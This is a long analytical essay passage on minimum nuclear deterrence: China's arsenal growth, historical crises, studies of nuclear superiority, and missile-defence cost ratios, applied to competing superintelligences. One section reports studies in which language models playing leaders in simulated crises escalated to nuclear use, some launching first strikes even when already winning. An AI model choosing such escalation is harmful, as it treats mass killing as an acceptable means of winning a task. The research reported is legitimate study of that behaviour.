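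Other explanations concern rank and power. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Nuclear Forces* (2021) argued that China was moving beyond a minimal deterrent and could become a "nuclear peer" of the United States in quality. Schneider (2024) expects rough parity in numbers by the mid-2030s if the Pentagon's projections are right, and thinks China could pull ahead sooner if they are too low. Whether the projections amount to parity depends on what he counts, since the Pentagon has projected at least 1,500 Chinese warheads by 2035, about two-fifths of the 3,708 in the American stockpile in 2022. Cheng thinks China is probably not aiming for parity.

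Domestic politics may have removed a restraint on China's nuclear arsenal. Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear expert quoted by Cheng, argues that power now rests with a small circle chosen for loyalty, which leaves less room for debate about nuclear policy. A comparison of the 2017 and 2020 editions of a Chinese military textbook found that the later one had dropped references to limits on nuclear forces. Mao's and Deng's authority kept the arsenal small, but Xi's could help it grow.

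Better information about the silos would help decide among these accounts. If China leaves many of them empty, it probably wants them mainly to absorb an attack. If it fills them all with missiles that carry several warheads each, simple retaliation becomes a less convincing explanation. Knowing the range and power of the new weapons would also help. Retaliation against American cities requires submarines and intercontinental missiles, while a war over Taiwan would give China more use for low-yield warheads on shorter-range missiles such as the DF-26, which can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Cheng thinks China is probably considering more weapons of that kind.

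The best evidence of China's aims will be when it stops expanding its arsenal. If it only wants to be able to retaliate, it should slow down once it is confident that enough warheads would reach their targets, and it should be willing to build fewer if the United States limited its missile defences. If it wants parity, it would keep building until it matched the American arsenal, whatever happened to the defences. For now, the early warning system and the silos are consistent with seeking assured retaliation, while the interest in low-yield weapons suggests that Taiwan is also a motive. The evidence that China wants parity is weaker because it rests mostly on projections.

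### How long the small force was enough

China took years after its first nuclear test to build a deterrent. Soviet nuclear threats in the crisis of 1969 showed that a country with a few bombs but no reliable way to deliver them could still be exposed. Wu finds that Washington and Moscow began to believe that China had some ability to retaliate only in the mid-1970s, after it had deployed the DF-3 missile. China's own leaders were not confident until the mid-1980s, when their missile force could launch independently.

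From the mid-1970s, China relied for about 45 years on a nuclear force that its opponents took seriously but that might well not have survived a determined first strike. Nobody attacked China with nuclear weapons in that time. It is uncertain how much the force contributed to this, because the United States had little to gain from an attack for much of the period.

No attack or failed threat ended China's reliance on a small force. China expanded its arsenal fastest when its ability to retaliate was already improving. In November 2020, shortly before the silos came to light, a former Chinese colonel said China could now hit back after a first strike. American sensors, precision weapons and missile defences gave China a reason to build, and its economy had grown enough to pay for the expansion, but its leaders also seem to have become less willing to live with uncertainty. In *US strategy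 and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity*, Lieber and Press (2023) treated China as a leading nuclear power alongside the United States and Russia, and expected it to go from about 350 deliverable warheads to about 700 within a few years.

China also had time. About 15 years passed between its first road-mobile intercontinental missiles and the discovery of the silo fields, while its industry was catching up with that of the United States. Wu thought China's economic and technical capacity made it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level. A weaker superintelligence might have neither advantage if its rival was pulling further ahead in industry and could make in months the advances that took the United States decades.

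## How weak nuclear powers have fared in crises with strong ones

Long stretches of China's history are poor evidence of whether minimum deterrence works, because nobody had much reason to attack. Crises are better evidence because the stronger side has something to gain by attacking, and its leaders may record why they held back. The table describes three confrontations between unequal nuclear powers.

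| Crisis | Stronger side | Weaker side | Approximate ratio | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | United States: 5,000 strategic warheads | Soviet Union: 300 | 17 to 1 | Soviet missiles left Cuba in return for American concessions |
| Sino-Soviet border, 1969 | Soviet Union: over 10,000 warheads | China: about 50 | 200 to 1 | China agreed to talks |
| North Korea, 2017 | United States: about 3,800 warheads | North Korea: 10 to 60 | Between 60 and 380 to 1 | No attack, and North Korea kept its weapons |

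The figures for the Cuban missile crisis are Robert McNamara's later estimate of the weapons each side could have used against the other's homeland. The other two rows give total stockpiles, and many of the Chinese and North Korean weapons could not have reached the opponent's main cities.

### Cuba, 1962

In October 1962, American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, wanted to bomb them. President John F. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev removed the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

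Kennedy secretly taped many of the meetings he held during the Cuban missile crisis, so the evidence is unusually good. On the first day he said it made little difference whether the missile that blew you up came from the Soviet Union or from 90 miles away. On 21 October he asked whether an air strike could destroy all the missiles in Cuba. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied that the best he could offer was to destroy 90% of the known missiles.

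Kennedy had largely settled on the blockade by then, and fear that a few missiles would survive a first strike was only one of his reasons. He also expected the Soviet Union to answer an attack on Cuba by seizing West Berlin, and his brother Robert compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor.

The strike under discussion would also have hit only the missiles in Cuba. A better test of minimum deterrence came during the Berlin crisis a year earlier, when American officials studied a surprise attack on the Soviet Union's own small long-range force. They thought it had a fair chance of success but could not rule out millions of American deaths. Kennedy never adopted the plan. The prospect of retaliation weighed against it, but so did some advisers' horror at the idea of starting a nuclear war.

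In the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev had more to fear than Kennedy because the Soviet Union would have suffered far worse in a nuclear war and American conventional forces dominated the Caribbean. McGeorge Bundy, who advised Kennedy throughout, concluded that American superiority had hardly mattered. Yet the Soviet Union, the weaker side, made the larger public concession. Its small arsenal may have protected it from attack without winning the dispute over Cuba.

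American intelligence missed roughly a hundred short-range nuclear weapons that Soviet forces in Cuba had for use against an invasion. Washington learned of them only decades later. Because it did not know about them at the time, they could not have deterred an invasion, though they might have destroyed the invading force.

### The border clashes of 1969

In March 1969 China, whose nuclear arsenal was five years old, attacked a nuclear superpower. Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri river, and killed about 30 men. The Soviet Union struck back on the island and later in Xinjiang, in China's far west, and began hinting at a much larger attack. In August a Soviet embassy official in Washington asked an American diplomat how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations.

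The Soviet threats worked at least partly. China, the weaker side, gave up no territory, but fear of nuclear attack evidently pushed it to negotiate. Its prime minister, Zhou Enlai, met his Soviet counterpart at Beijing airport in September, and formal talks opened in October. Chinese leaders were frightened enough to leave Beijing that month in case the talks were cover for an attack.

Evidence that Soviet leaders feared Chinese retaliation is much harder to find. The best-known account comes from Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected and was repeating what colleagues had told him. In his version, the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, favoured a massive nuclear attack, while General Nikolai Ogarkov warned that a few bombs would not finish a country as large as China and that the Soviet Union would face an endless war. Officials also worried about radioactive fallout on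 Soviet territory. President Richard Nixon told his advisers in August that the United States could not allow China to be smashed, and American officials made their concern public.

China's size, its capacity for guerrilla war and the American reaction all made a Soviet attack unattractive, and would have done so even if China had had no nuclear weapons. Some historians also doubt that Moscow ever meant to attack. The crisis is therefore poor evidence that a few dozen nuclear weapons restrained an opponent with 200 times as many. This is consistent with Wu's finding that Moscow did not take the threat of Chinese retaliation seriously until the mid-1970s.

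### North Korea in 2017 and since

North Korea tested missiles that could probably reach the American mainland in July and November 2017, and it exploded its most powerful bomb that September. President Donald Trump threatened "fire and fury", and his officials discussed a limited strike that the press called a "bloody nose". The United States did not attack. Trump met the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, in 2018 and 2019 but did not get him to disarm.

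North Korea could do enormous damage without using a nuclear weapon. Greater Seoul is within range of its artillery, and the Congressional Research Service estimated in 2017 that conventional fighting alone could kill between 30,000 and 300,000 people in the first days. Steve Bannon, Trump's chief strategist, said there was no military solution until somebody dealt with the conventional threat to Seoul.

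An earlier crisis helps separate the fear of nuclear retaliation from the fear of conventional war. In 1994 President Bill Clinton's administration considered bombing North Korea's main reactor. North Korea had at most one or two bombs and no missile that could reach the United States, but American commanders expected a war to cause about 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in three months. Clinton accepted a negotiated deal. Conventional damage was a strong reason for restraint then, so the nuclear arsenal cannot fully explain restraint in 2017.

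North Korea's growing ability to hit American cities may even have strengthened the case for attacking before that ability matured. Senator Lindsey Graham said in August 2017 that Trump had told him that, if war came, thousands would die "over there" and not in the United States. That argument would no longer hold once North Korea had a missile that could reliably reach the United States. Kim used the time he gained to build up his arsenal, which independent analysts estimated at about 50 warheads by the mid-2020s. A 2022 North Korean law calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the country's nuclear command system.

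Most American records from 2017 are still secret, so this account rests on public statements and memoirs. These sources suggest that much of the damage a weak nuclear power threatens, D in Gallois's inequality, can be damage to a nearby target it holds hostage.

### Does the side with more warheads win?

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, examined 20 high-stakes confrontations between nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2001. States with more warheads than their opponents achieved their basic goals more often. His later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, covers 52 pairings of states, or "dyads", and estimates that the state with the larger arsenal was more than ten times as likely to succeed as the state with the smaller one.

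Kroenig treats a crisis as a contest in taking risks. Each side raises the danger of a war neither wants, until one gives way. A state with a larger arsenal expects to suffer less in that war, so it is willing to accept more danger.

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached a different result in the same journal issue, as CNAS's *How worried should U.S. policymakers be about nuclear blackmail?* (2014) recounts. They studied more than 200 threats made between 1918 and 2001, in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour or face military force. Most of the targets had no nuclear weapons. Threats from nuclear states succeeded no more often than those from other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory and that using them would harm the attacker too much for the threat to be believable.

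Both sets of results could be correct, because the two studies measure different things. Kroenig's winners include states that only kept what they had, while Sechser and Fuhrmann count only demands for change. Kroenig also compares larger nuclear arsenals with smaller ones, while Sechser and Fuhrmann mainly compare having nuclear weapons with having none.

Nuclear superiority can help a state in bargaining without making a disarming attack worthwhile. In a simple example, two states dispute a territory that each values as highly as five of its cities. A nuclear war would destroy ten of the stronger state's cities and 100 of the weaker state's. The stronger state can therefore accept up to a 50% risk of war to get its way (5 ÷ 10), and the weaker only 5% (5 ÷ 100), so the stronger state should win the bargaining. But if it attacked outright and retaliation still destroyed ten of its cities,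 it would lose twice what the territory is worth to it.

The result depends on the stakes. If the territory is worth only a tenth of a city to the stronger state, it will accept no more than a 1% risk, and the weaker state can outlast it. Superiority then brings no advantage, which is closer to what Sechser and Fuhrmann found.

It also changes with the size of the smaller arsenal. If war would cost the stronger state 90 cities, its limit is about 5.6%, almost the same as the weaker state's. Charles Glaser made a similar objection in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Kroenig's later book, arguing that once each side can destroy the other, comparing how many cities and people each would lose does little to predict who will yield. On this reasoning, a minimum deterrent is the force most vulnerable to superiority in bargaining, because it can do enough harm to prevent an attack but leaves the two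 sides with very different amounts to lose.

### What so few cases can support

Kroenig's 52 observations cover only 26 pairs of states, because his data list each pair twice, once from each side. Higgins et al., in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reanalysed the data and objected that this double counting distorts the standard errors, which measure how far a result might be due to chance. They also found that superior and inferior states differed in so many other ways that the estimated effect of superiority depended heavily on the statistical model. An assured second-strike capability, however, was associated with victory under many different models.

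That finding suggests that a nuclear force's survivability matters more than its size, as minimum deterrence assumes. But the states with the most survivable forces were mostly the superpowers, which were also rich, well armed and experienced in crises. Twenty crises are too few to separate the effect of survivability from the effects of those other advantages.

Even a pattern that looks strong could be luck. If each side were equally likely to win each of 20 independent crises, the side with more warheads would still win at least 14 of them about 6% of the time. Many of the actual crises involved the same two superpowers and similar quarrels, so they provide less evidence than 20 independent ones would.

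For a state that relies on deterrence, the more important finding is that no state in these crises launched a disarming nuclear attack. But if each crisis had carried a 14% chance of such an attack, there would still have been about a 5% chance of seeing none in 20, so the record doesn't rule out a risk that high. Leaders also choose their crises, and a weak state that expects to lose may give way before one begins, in which case the record omits it.

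*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that nuclear crises follow different logics. Scholars therefore reach estimates of the effect of nuclear weapons that range from none to substantial, depending on which crises they include and how they code them. An average across all crises may not describe any particular one well.

### Simulated crises between AI models

Researchers can simulate as many crises as they like, and some now use language models to play the leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games, six between each pair of models and one for each model against itself. On every turn, both players announced what they intended to do and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population.

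State Alpha had 1,944 warheads, accurate missiles and well-protected forces. State Beta had 347 warheads and weaker command systems, but 140 army divisions to Alpha's 16. Both had far more weapons than a minimum deterrent needs.

The models reached at least the level of battlefield nuclear use in 95% of the games and threatened attacks on cities in 76%. The first figure may slightly overstate actual use, because it counts every action at or above that level, and two of the highest are threats. All-out nuclear attack occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when simulated accidents raised a lesser choice to that level.

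Threats had limited effect. Payne counted 285 statements of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and opponents reduced their level of force on the next turn after 27% of them. After a move at or above the level of battlefield nuclear use, opponents did so 18% of the time by one of his counts and 14% by another count of only 28 cases. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. To tell whether the threats achieved anything, one would also need to know how often opponents reduced their level of force without being threatened.

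Having more warheads seems to have made little difference. Alpha, the side with more warheads, won 10 of the 18 games between different models. It was the designated aggressor in every game, so its slight edge may not have come from its arsenal. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against another model, apparently because its opponents learned that it would hold back. In games with a deadline, it won 75% and reached the level of battlefield nuclear use every time.

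The game's rules help explain the violence. Territory went to whichever side escalated further, and a threat to destroy cities counted in full only after one side had used a nuclear weapon. In one scenario, players were told that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. Nuclear war cost a player territory and armed forces, but Payne's rules list no separate penalty for destroyed cities. In Gallois's terms, G was large and D was very small. The game also had no option for destroying the opponent's arsenal in a surprise attack, so it tested coercion more than minimum deterrence.

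### Experiments that disagree

Two August 2026 papers with different designs found very different rates of nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise real countries in 76 crisis scenarios, with five options in each. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the last move of a board-style game in which only their side had nuclear weapons.

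| Experiment | Opponent | Could the opponent retaliate with nuclear weapons? | How often models used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Another model, over many turns | Yes | Battlefield level or above in 95% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | None; single questions | Depended on the scenario | Under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | A fixed history of nine moves | No | Five of nine models in nearly every condition |

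GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies. It chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study, reached the battlefield level in every one of Payne's games with a deadline, and launched in all of Touchent's English-language runs. The same model can therefore appear restrained or aggressive depending on the task. Part of the reason is that Jensen and colleagues offered no reward for winning and always included the option of not escalating.

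In the benchmark, models chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model, and nuclear use much less often. They chose one or the other in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The difference may reflect an understanding that weak nuclear powers depend more on such threats, or simply the way people write about North Korea. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers matched in only 43% of cases.

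Touchent's game comes closest to the situation a weaker side should fear most, in which the stronger side can strike without retaliation. In one version, the model's side was already certain to win, so the only thing it could gain by launching was the removal of its rival. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 still launched in every English run. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones, where its reasoning often included moral costs that the instructions had left out.

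Touchent did not give the defenceless side any weapons, so the results show how some models act without a deterrent but not how small a deterrent would restrain them. A follow-up experiment could give that side a few weapons, set the chance of retaliation at 1%, then 5%, then 20%, and record when each model stops launching. This would measure the threshold Wu looked for in history.

Older experiments do not settle the matter. *Escalation Risks*, a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, put models in charge of several invented countries. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), every model in that study escalated at first, but peaceful actions outnumbered violent ones and nuclear attacks were rare. Max Lamparth and colleagues, whose study Payne also cites, found models more aggressive than human experts in a simulated crisis between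 the United States and China. Payne's own games had no human players for comparison.

### From a game to a system with something to lose

A language model in one of these games has no cities, factories or backups to protect, so it loses nothing when its imaginary country is destroyed. The researcher also usually tells it to win. Its training text includes decades of Cold War strategy, so it may be continuing a familiar kind of story. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), another study of models in conflict, does not claim that models behave like human leaders or states.

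A superintelligence with real assets would differ from the models in Payne's games in the ways that matter most to deterrence. It might have lasting aims that a war could ruin, and it could check whether its opponent's weapons worked. The games still give reason to doubt that a system that understands deterrence will be restrained by it, because the models discussed credibility and the danger of escalation fluently and then escalated. The games also show that a few mild answers in testing do not reliably predict what a system would do when facing defeat by a deadline.

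Horowitz writes that the evidence needed to assess AI's effect on strategic stability empirically does not yet exist. The shortage is worse for unequal superintelligences. Kennedy and Khrushchev misread each other, but neither could think many times faster than the other or find every hidden weapon by inference from fragmentary data. The ratios of 17 to 1 and 200 to 1 compared warheads, not intelligence. Payne's players came from the same generation of models and differed mainly in temperament. Nobody has yet published results from a contest in which a much more capable system, free to search for a way to avoid retaliation, faces a much weaker one with a handful of hidden weapons.

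## How large a capability gap deterrence can bridge

Past crises cannot show how far a weaker superintelligence could fall behind before its deterrent failed. The best available evidence is what weapons and countermeasures cost and how long they take to build. A side that can add weapons more cheaply than its rival can neutralise them, and can add them soon enough, may still be able to retaliate even if it is far behind.

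### Why an AI lead could reverse the cost ratio

Pimpale's argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio between missiles and interceptors. In his example, AI shifts this ratio against the weaker side by cutting the price of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000, while a missile still costs $1 million.

He expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, but his example needs the interceptor to become a hundred times cheaper, falling from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold fall would bring it to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and a rival with an equal budget could then only break even.

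The forecast does not depend on better robots, because much of a rocket's price covers office work. Pimpale found from the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, that they spent 28% to 48% of their money on research and development and another 21% to 22% on administration, legal work and sales. The remaining 31% to 51% went on making and launching rockets, which includes materials, manual work and more engineering. Parts are expensive for similar reasons. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to tell which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. Pimpale expects larger savings on weapons, since defence contractors do more paperwork and have to hire people with security clearances.

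These accounts alone support a smaller saving than tenfold. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing and changed nothing else, costs would fall to between 31% and 51% of their present level, making rockets two or three times cheaper. To reach a tenfold saving, AI would also have to cut the remaining costs by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Suppliers would achieve some of that by automating their own offices, but automating research and office work would do little to lower the price of metal, propellant or welding.

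Pimpale's figures for ground-based interceptors show the same limit. An American interceptor now costs about $70 million. He thinks a more efficient company could make it for a quarter of that without AI, and that AI could bring it down to about $3 million. But each interceptor sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, and AI would barely reduce that. Their combined cost would fall from $91 million to $24 million, less than a fourfold saving, unless several interceptors shared a launch site.

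### The price of a defence in space

The largest disagreement over costs concerns interceptors in orbit. These satellites would ram a missile during its boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, before it can release warheads and decoys. Because satellites circle the Earth, most are in the wrong place at any given moment. Pimpale roughly estimates that 10,000 satellites are needed for each missile fired from one spot, so stopping ten missiles from a single submarine would take 100,000. He thinks AI could make that possible for about $20 billion.

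The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) priced a similar task in May 2026 as part of a national missile defence that it expected to cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) reports that the space layer would engage ten intercontinental missiles launched at almost the same time. The satellites would last only five years because they must orbit low enough for the thin upper atmosphere to slow them. The table applies that lifetime to Pimpale's constellation too, which means buying it four times in 20 years.

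| | CBO | Pimpale |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites needed to engage ten missiles | 7,800 | 100,000 |
| Price of each satellite | $22 million | About $100,000, plus the same again for launch |
| Cost over 20 years | About $720 billion | About $80 billion |
| Cost per missile engaged | $72 billion | $8 billion |

Launch prices explain little of the difference between CBO's estimate and Pimpale's. Payload, a space-industry publication, reports that CBO assumed $500 per kilogram, against Pimpale's $100. For Pimpale's one-tonne satellite, that adds only $400,000. The estimates differ mainly on the satellite itself, which CBO expects to cost more than 200 times as much as Pimpale does. In *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) used $1.3 million per interceptor in their own model, a figure based on a design from about 1990, and called even that an unlikely best case. Pimpale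 relied on estimates from the same programme and assumed that AI and mass production would cut costs by about a further 90%.

Even if Pimpale's price is right, a spending race between missiles and space-based interceptors favours the weaker side. The stronger side would have to spend $8 billion for every extra missile in a salvo, so the weaker side could spend $800 million on each missile and still have a tenfold cost advantage. Pimpale accepts that defence against an intact arsenal is probably implausible. His interceptors only have to stop the missiles that survive a first strike, so the plan depends on how cheaply the attacker can destroy the others on the ground or under the sea.

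The weaker side can also make the defence more expensive with fairly simple changes. If a missile's engines burn for a shorter time, the satellites have less time to reach it. Suppose the defender needs 30 seconds to react and its interceptors fly at 4 km per second. Shortening the burn from 190 to 100 seconds then multiplies the number of satellites needed by about five, by Stein and colleagues' method. They calculate that stopping a handful of such fast-burning North Korean missiles would require more than 5,000 interceptors. The physicist Richard Garwin suggested in 1990 that the Soviet Union could build such missiles by accepting a lighter payload.

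Shooting at the satellites may be cheaper still. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, estimated that undefended interceptors in orbit would cost about 40 times as much as the small ground-launched missiles needed to destroy them. Stein and colleagues caution that the anti-satellite missiles China and Russia have tested probably cost much more than those in the study.

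The stronger side has better prospects for interception later in the flight, when the warheads are coasting through space. A warhead is heavy because it contains a bomb, but the device that rams it can be very light, so one rocket might carry dozens of these devices. If Pimpale's $3 million interceptor carried 30, each shot would cost $100,000, the price in his example. Including a $21 million silo would raise that to $800,000.

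Decoys are light too, so the result depends on how well the defence can tell them from warheads. Pimpale suggests hitting each object with a laser pulse, which would nudge a light decoy off course but hardly move a warhead. Telling the two apart is largely a matter of interpreting data, so a lead in AI may help more with this than with any other part of missile defence. If the stronger side can't tell them apart, it has to buy a shot for every decoy.

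### A bound on the spending gap

A simple sum turns these prices into a limit. Suppose the weaker side spends b on weapons that cost c each, and the stronger side spends B on neutralising them at a cost of C each. The weaker side has b/c weapons and its rival can neutralise B/C of them, which leaves

b/c − B/C

Some weapons remain as long as

B/b < C/c

The left-hand side is the stronger side's spending divided by the weaker side's, and the right-hand side is the cost-exchange ratio, which is therefore the largest spending gap the weaker side can withstand. The table starts with Pimpale's illustrative prices and varies how much AI saves the stronger side, while the weaker side's missile stays at $1 million.

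| Saving from AI | Cost of neutralising one missile | What the stronger side must spend to leave none |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | Ten times its rival's budget |
| Threefold, roughly what the launch companies' accounts suggest | $3.3 million | 3.3 times its rival's budget |
| Tenfold, Pimpale's forecast | $1 million | The same as its rival |
| A hundredfold, Pimpale's example | $100,000 | A tenth of its rival's budget |

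In the last row, the weaker side would have to spend ten times as much as its rival to keep up, which a poorer state could not do.

Very small arsenals are more fragile than the cost-exchange ratio, C/c, suggests, because a deterrent usually needs more than one surviving weapon. If it needs m survivors out of a force of N, the limit on the spending gap becomes (C/c)(1 − m/N). With a ratio of ten and 20 survivors needed, a force of 1,000 missiles can hold out against an opponent that spends 9.8 times as much, but a force of 50 can hold out against only six times as much. A force of 20 cannot lose any missiles and still deter.

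The weaker side may have useful AI of its own, which would make its missiles cheaper as well. Suppose AI divides the stronger side's costs by f and the weaker side's by g. Using the original prices for C and c, the condition is

(B/b) × (f/g) < C/c

Deterrence holds only if the gap in spending multiplied by the gap in AI cost savings stays below the original ratio. With a ratio of ten, the weaker side can just hold out against a rival that spends three times as much and whose AI saves three times as much, because the product is nine. If that rival spent five times as much, the product would be fifteen and deterrence would fail. Even a mediocre AI helps the weaker side considerably. If the stronger side's AI cuts its costs tenfold and the weaker side's cuts them only threefold, the weaker side can still withstand a rival with up to three times its budget.

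Two superintelligences running their own factories might not care about money, but they would still have limited energy, materials and machine time. The same calculation applies to these resources. An intercontinental missile weighs roughly 35 to 200 tonnes. On Pimpale's figures, each extra missile in a salvo requires 10,000 tonnes of interceptors in orbit. On CBO's figures, it requires 780 satellites, or 780 tonnes if each weighs one tonne. The defence therefore needs about four to 300 times the weight of each extra missile. A superintelligence cannot reduce that weight just by thinking faster, though it might design a much lighter interceptor or find a different way to stop the missile.

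### What the bound leaves out

The formula assumes that the stronger side pays separately for each weapon it neutralises, but much of its spending would go on systems that work against any number of weapons. Suppose it spends $50 billion on satellites that can follow missile trucks, and then $10 million to destroy each truck. The average cost per truck is $510 million if there are 100 trucks, but only $60 million if there are 1,000. The weaker side would have to buy ten times as many trucks to raise its rival's total cost by about 18%, from $51 billion to $60 billion. Common-cause failure is the extreme case, because each additional weapon then costs almost nothing to neutralise.

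Decoys, by contrast, help the weaker side. If a false truck costs $100,000 and the rival has to spend $10 million to destroy it, the rival spends a hundred times as much on that item. But good surveillance can make hiding more expensive. In his longer essay on counterforce, Pimpale describes a contest in which the weaker side covers its roads with wire mesh to block radar, then adds cloth to block cameras. The stronger side responds with lasers that detect exhaust fumes. The weaker side then needs ventilated, sealed tunnels or electric trucks, and ends up with something like the shelters that the United States considered for its MX missile and abandoned in the 1980s. Its trucks may survive, but they are no longer a cheap deterrent.

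The stronger side will also choose the cheapest method for each type of weapon. A missile that would cost $8 billion to stop from space may take only one or two accurate warheads to destroy in its silo. The relevant ratio is therefore the one for the weaker side's weapons that are hardest to destroy, and adding easy targets does little to improve it.

Torpedoes and bombers avoid the defences in space. Pimpale considers a more desperate way around them, in which the weaker side would set off, on its own territory, bombs designed to spread as much fallout as possible. He thinks this threat could deter a much more advanced rival, since the fallout could kill tens of thousands to millions of people there, but most of it would land close to the bombs. The rival could also prepare shelters and food stocks, so the threat would weaken over time. It would be weaker still against a superintelligence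 acting for itself, because fallout harms people far more than machines.

The bound is best used to judge whether deterrence is becoming easier or harder. If the ratio is falling, a force that is sufficient today will eventually fall short. The French and Chinese increases suggest that governments already expect the minimum to rise.

### How long a lead has to last

A favourable cost ratio doesn't help if the new weapons arrive too late. Pimpale estimates that gaining the ability to disarm a rival would take two to five years, with two to four for the satellites and drones that find submarines and three to five for a useful missile defence. The weaker side keeps its deterrent if it can notice the danger and respond faster than that.

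Pimpale believes a country could put up mesh tunnels and decoy trucks within months. Other responses, such as building a new class of submarine, are far too slow. If the stronger side needs 36 months to finish its system and the weaker side recognises its purpose after 12, the weaker side has 24 months left, which is enough to cover its roads with mesh but not to replace its submarine fleet. If it has put nearly all its warheads on submarines, it may have no response it can finish in time.

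Pimpale's two to five years could easily be too short. Physical experiments will delay the work, and he doubts whether AI can replace the practical knowledge that factories need to make hundreds of thousands of interceptors to a consistent standard. A design can be finished long before anyone has built the production line or found enough rockets to launch the satellites. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* notes that even the Trump administration's optimistic estimate for Golden Dome, its planned missile defence, was three years, which would give a rival time to add warheads.

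Pimpale sets his scenario between 2032 and 2038 and assumes that by the early 2030s AI will be able to complete tasks that take several days. AI could reach that level sooner, but the factories, launch sites and test ranges might not be ready any earlier.

### Turning seven months into a number

Pimpale estimates that the United States currently leads China in AI by about seven months, though he thinks this could easily reverse. Most leading AI companies are closer together than this lead might suggest, because researchers often change employers and take their knowledge with them.

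One way to express the lead as a ratio is to use the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the same work takes a skilled person. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, has found that this length grows exponentially. If it doubles every four months, close to the recent pace, a lead of seven months is worth

2^(7/4) ≈ 3.4

So if the leader's AI can handle a ten-hour task, the follower's can handle one of about three hours.

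That doesn't give the leader 3.4 times the military power. The tasks are mostly software work, and an AI that can work alone for ten hours won't necessarily make interceptors 3.4 times cheaper than one that can work alone for three. The measure also leaves out how many copies of its AI each side can run, and each side's shipyards, missile factories and existing warheads.

Comparing the lead with the time it takes to build weapons is more useful. Suppose the leader begins a two-year programme to disarm its rival as soon as its AI is good enough. If the lead stays at seven months, the rival's AI will reach that level with 17 months of the programme left. A seven-month lead is therefore unlikely to be decisive unless it grows or the rival is also short of chips and factories.

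### How a lead could grow

A lead of the same length could become more valuable if AI progress speeds up. If both sides follow the same path seven months apart, the ratio between their capabilities depends on how fast AI is improving.

| Time for AI ability to double | What a seven-month lead is worth |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 2 times |
| 4 months | 3.4 times |
| 2 months | 11 times |
| 1 month | 128 times |

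AI that automates its own development might produce this acceleration. Delaney describes how a small lead could grow quickly once one group has automated AI research, because each improvement would speed up the next. He thinks chips and algorithms could still improve by many orders of magnitude. Pimpale expects a similar "flywheel" and adds that governments may begin to guard AI secrets closely, which would remove one of the main reasons competitors' capabilities stay similar.

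A faster pace could also widen the lead. If the leader's AI doubled in ability every three months and the follower's every four, the ratio between them would double every year. Starting from 3.4, it would reach almost seven after one year and nearly 14 after two. A deterrent that was adequate at the start of a two-year building programme might no longer be adequate at the end.

The main argument for fast catch-up is that ideas spread easily. Pimpale gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which reasoned through problems in writing before answering. Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek all had models that did this within one model generation. A follower can also train its AI on a better one's answers (distillation) or steal the finished model. Delaney notes that if a follower could still steal models once AI was improving itself, a large lead might never develop.

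A follower short of chips would still run fewer copies of a stolen model and find it harder to train the next version. Delaney also points out that many influential people in China doubt that today's type of AI will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China could be late to start catching up. Even so, catching up in AI is probably easier than catching up in heavy industry, because a model, unlike a shipyard, can be copied over the internet. China has the larger manufacturing base, so as the follower it might be well placed to use whatever it copied.

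Much therefore depends on whether research or production limits the pace of progress. If research does, a lead of a few months could grow into an enormous capability gap before the follower can react. If experiments and factories do, the leader spends much of its time waiting for them while the follower catches up. Pimpale's own account of the limits on production counts against the most extreme gaps, at least in weapons. Those limits would do less to slow improvements in analyzing existing satellite images or sonar recordings, which may need no new hardware.

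### What the weaker side can do with the time

If deterrence mainly provides time, its value depends on who can use that time to improve their AI. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* reaches different conclusions for different states.

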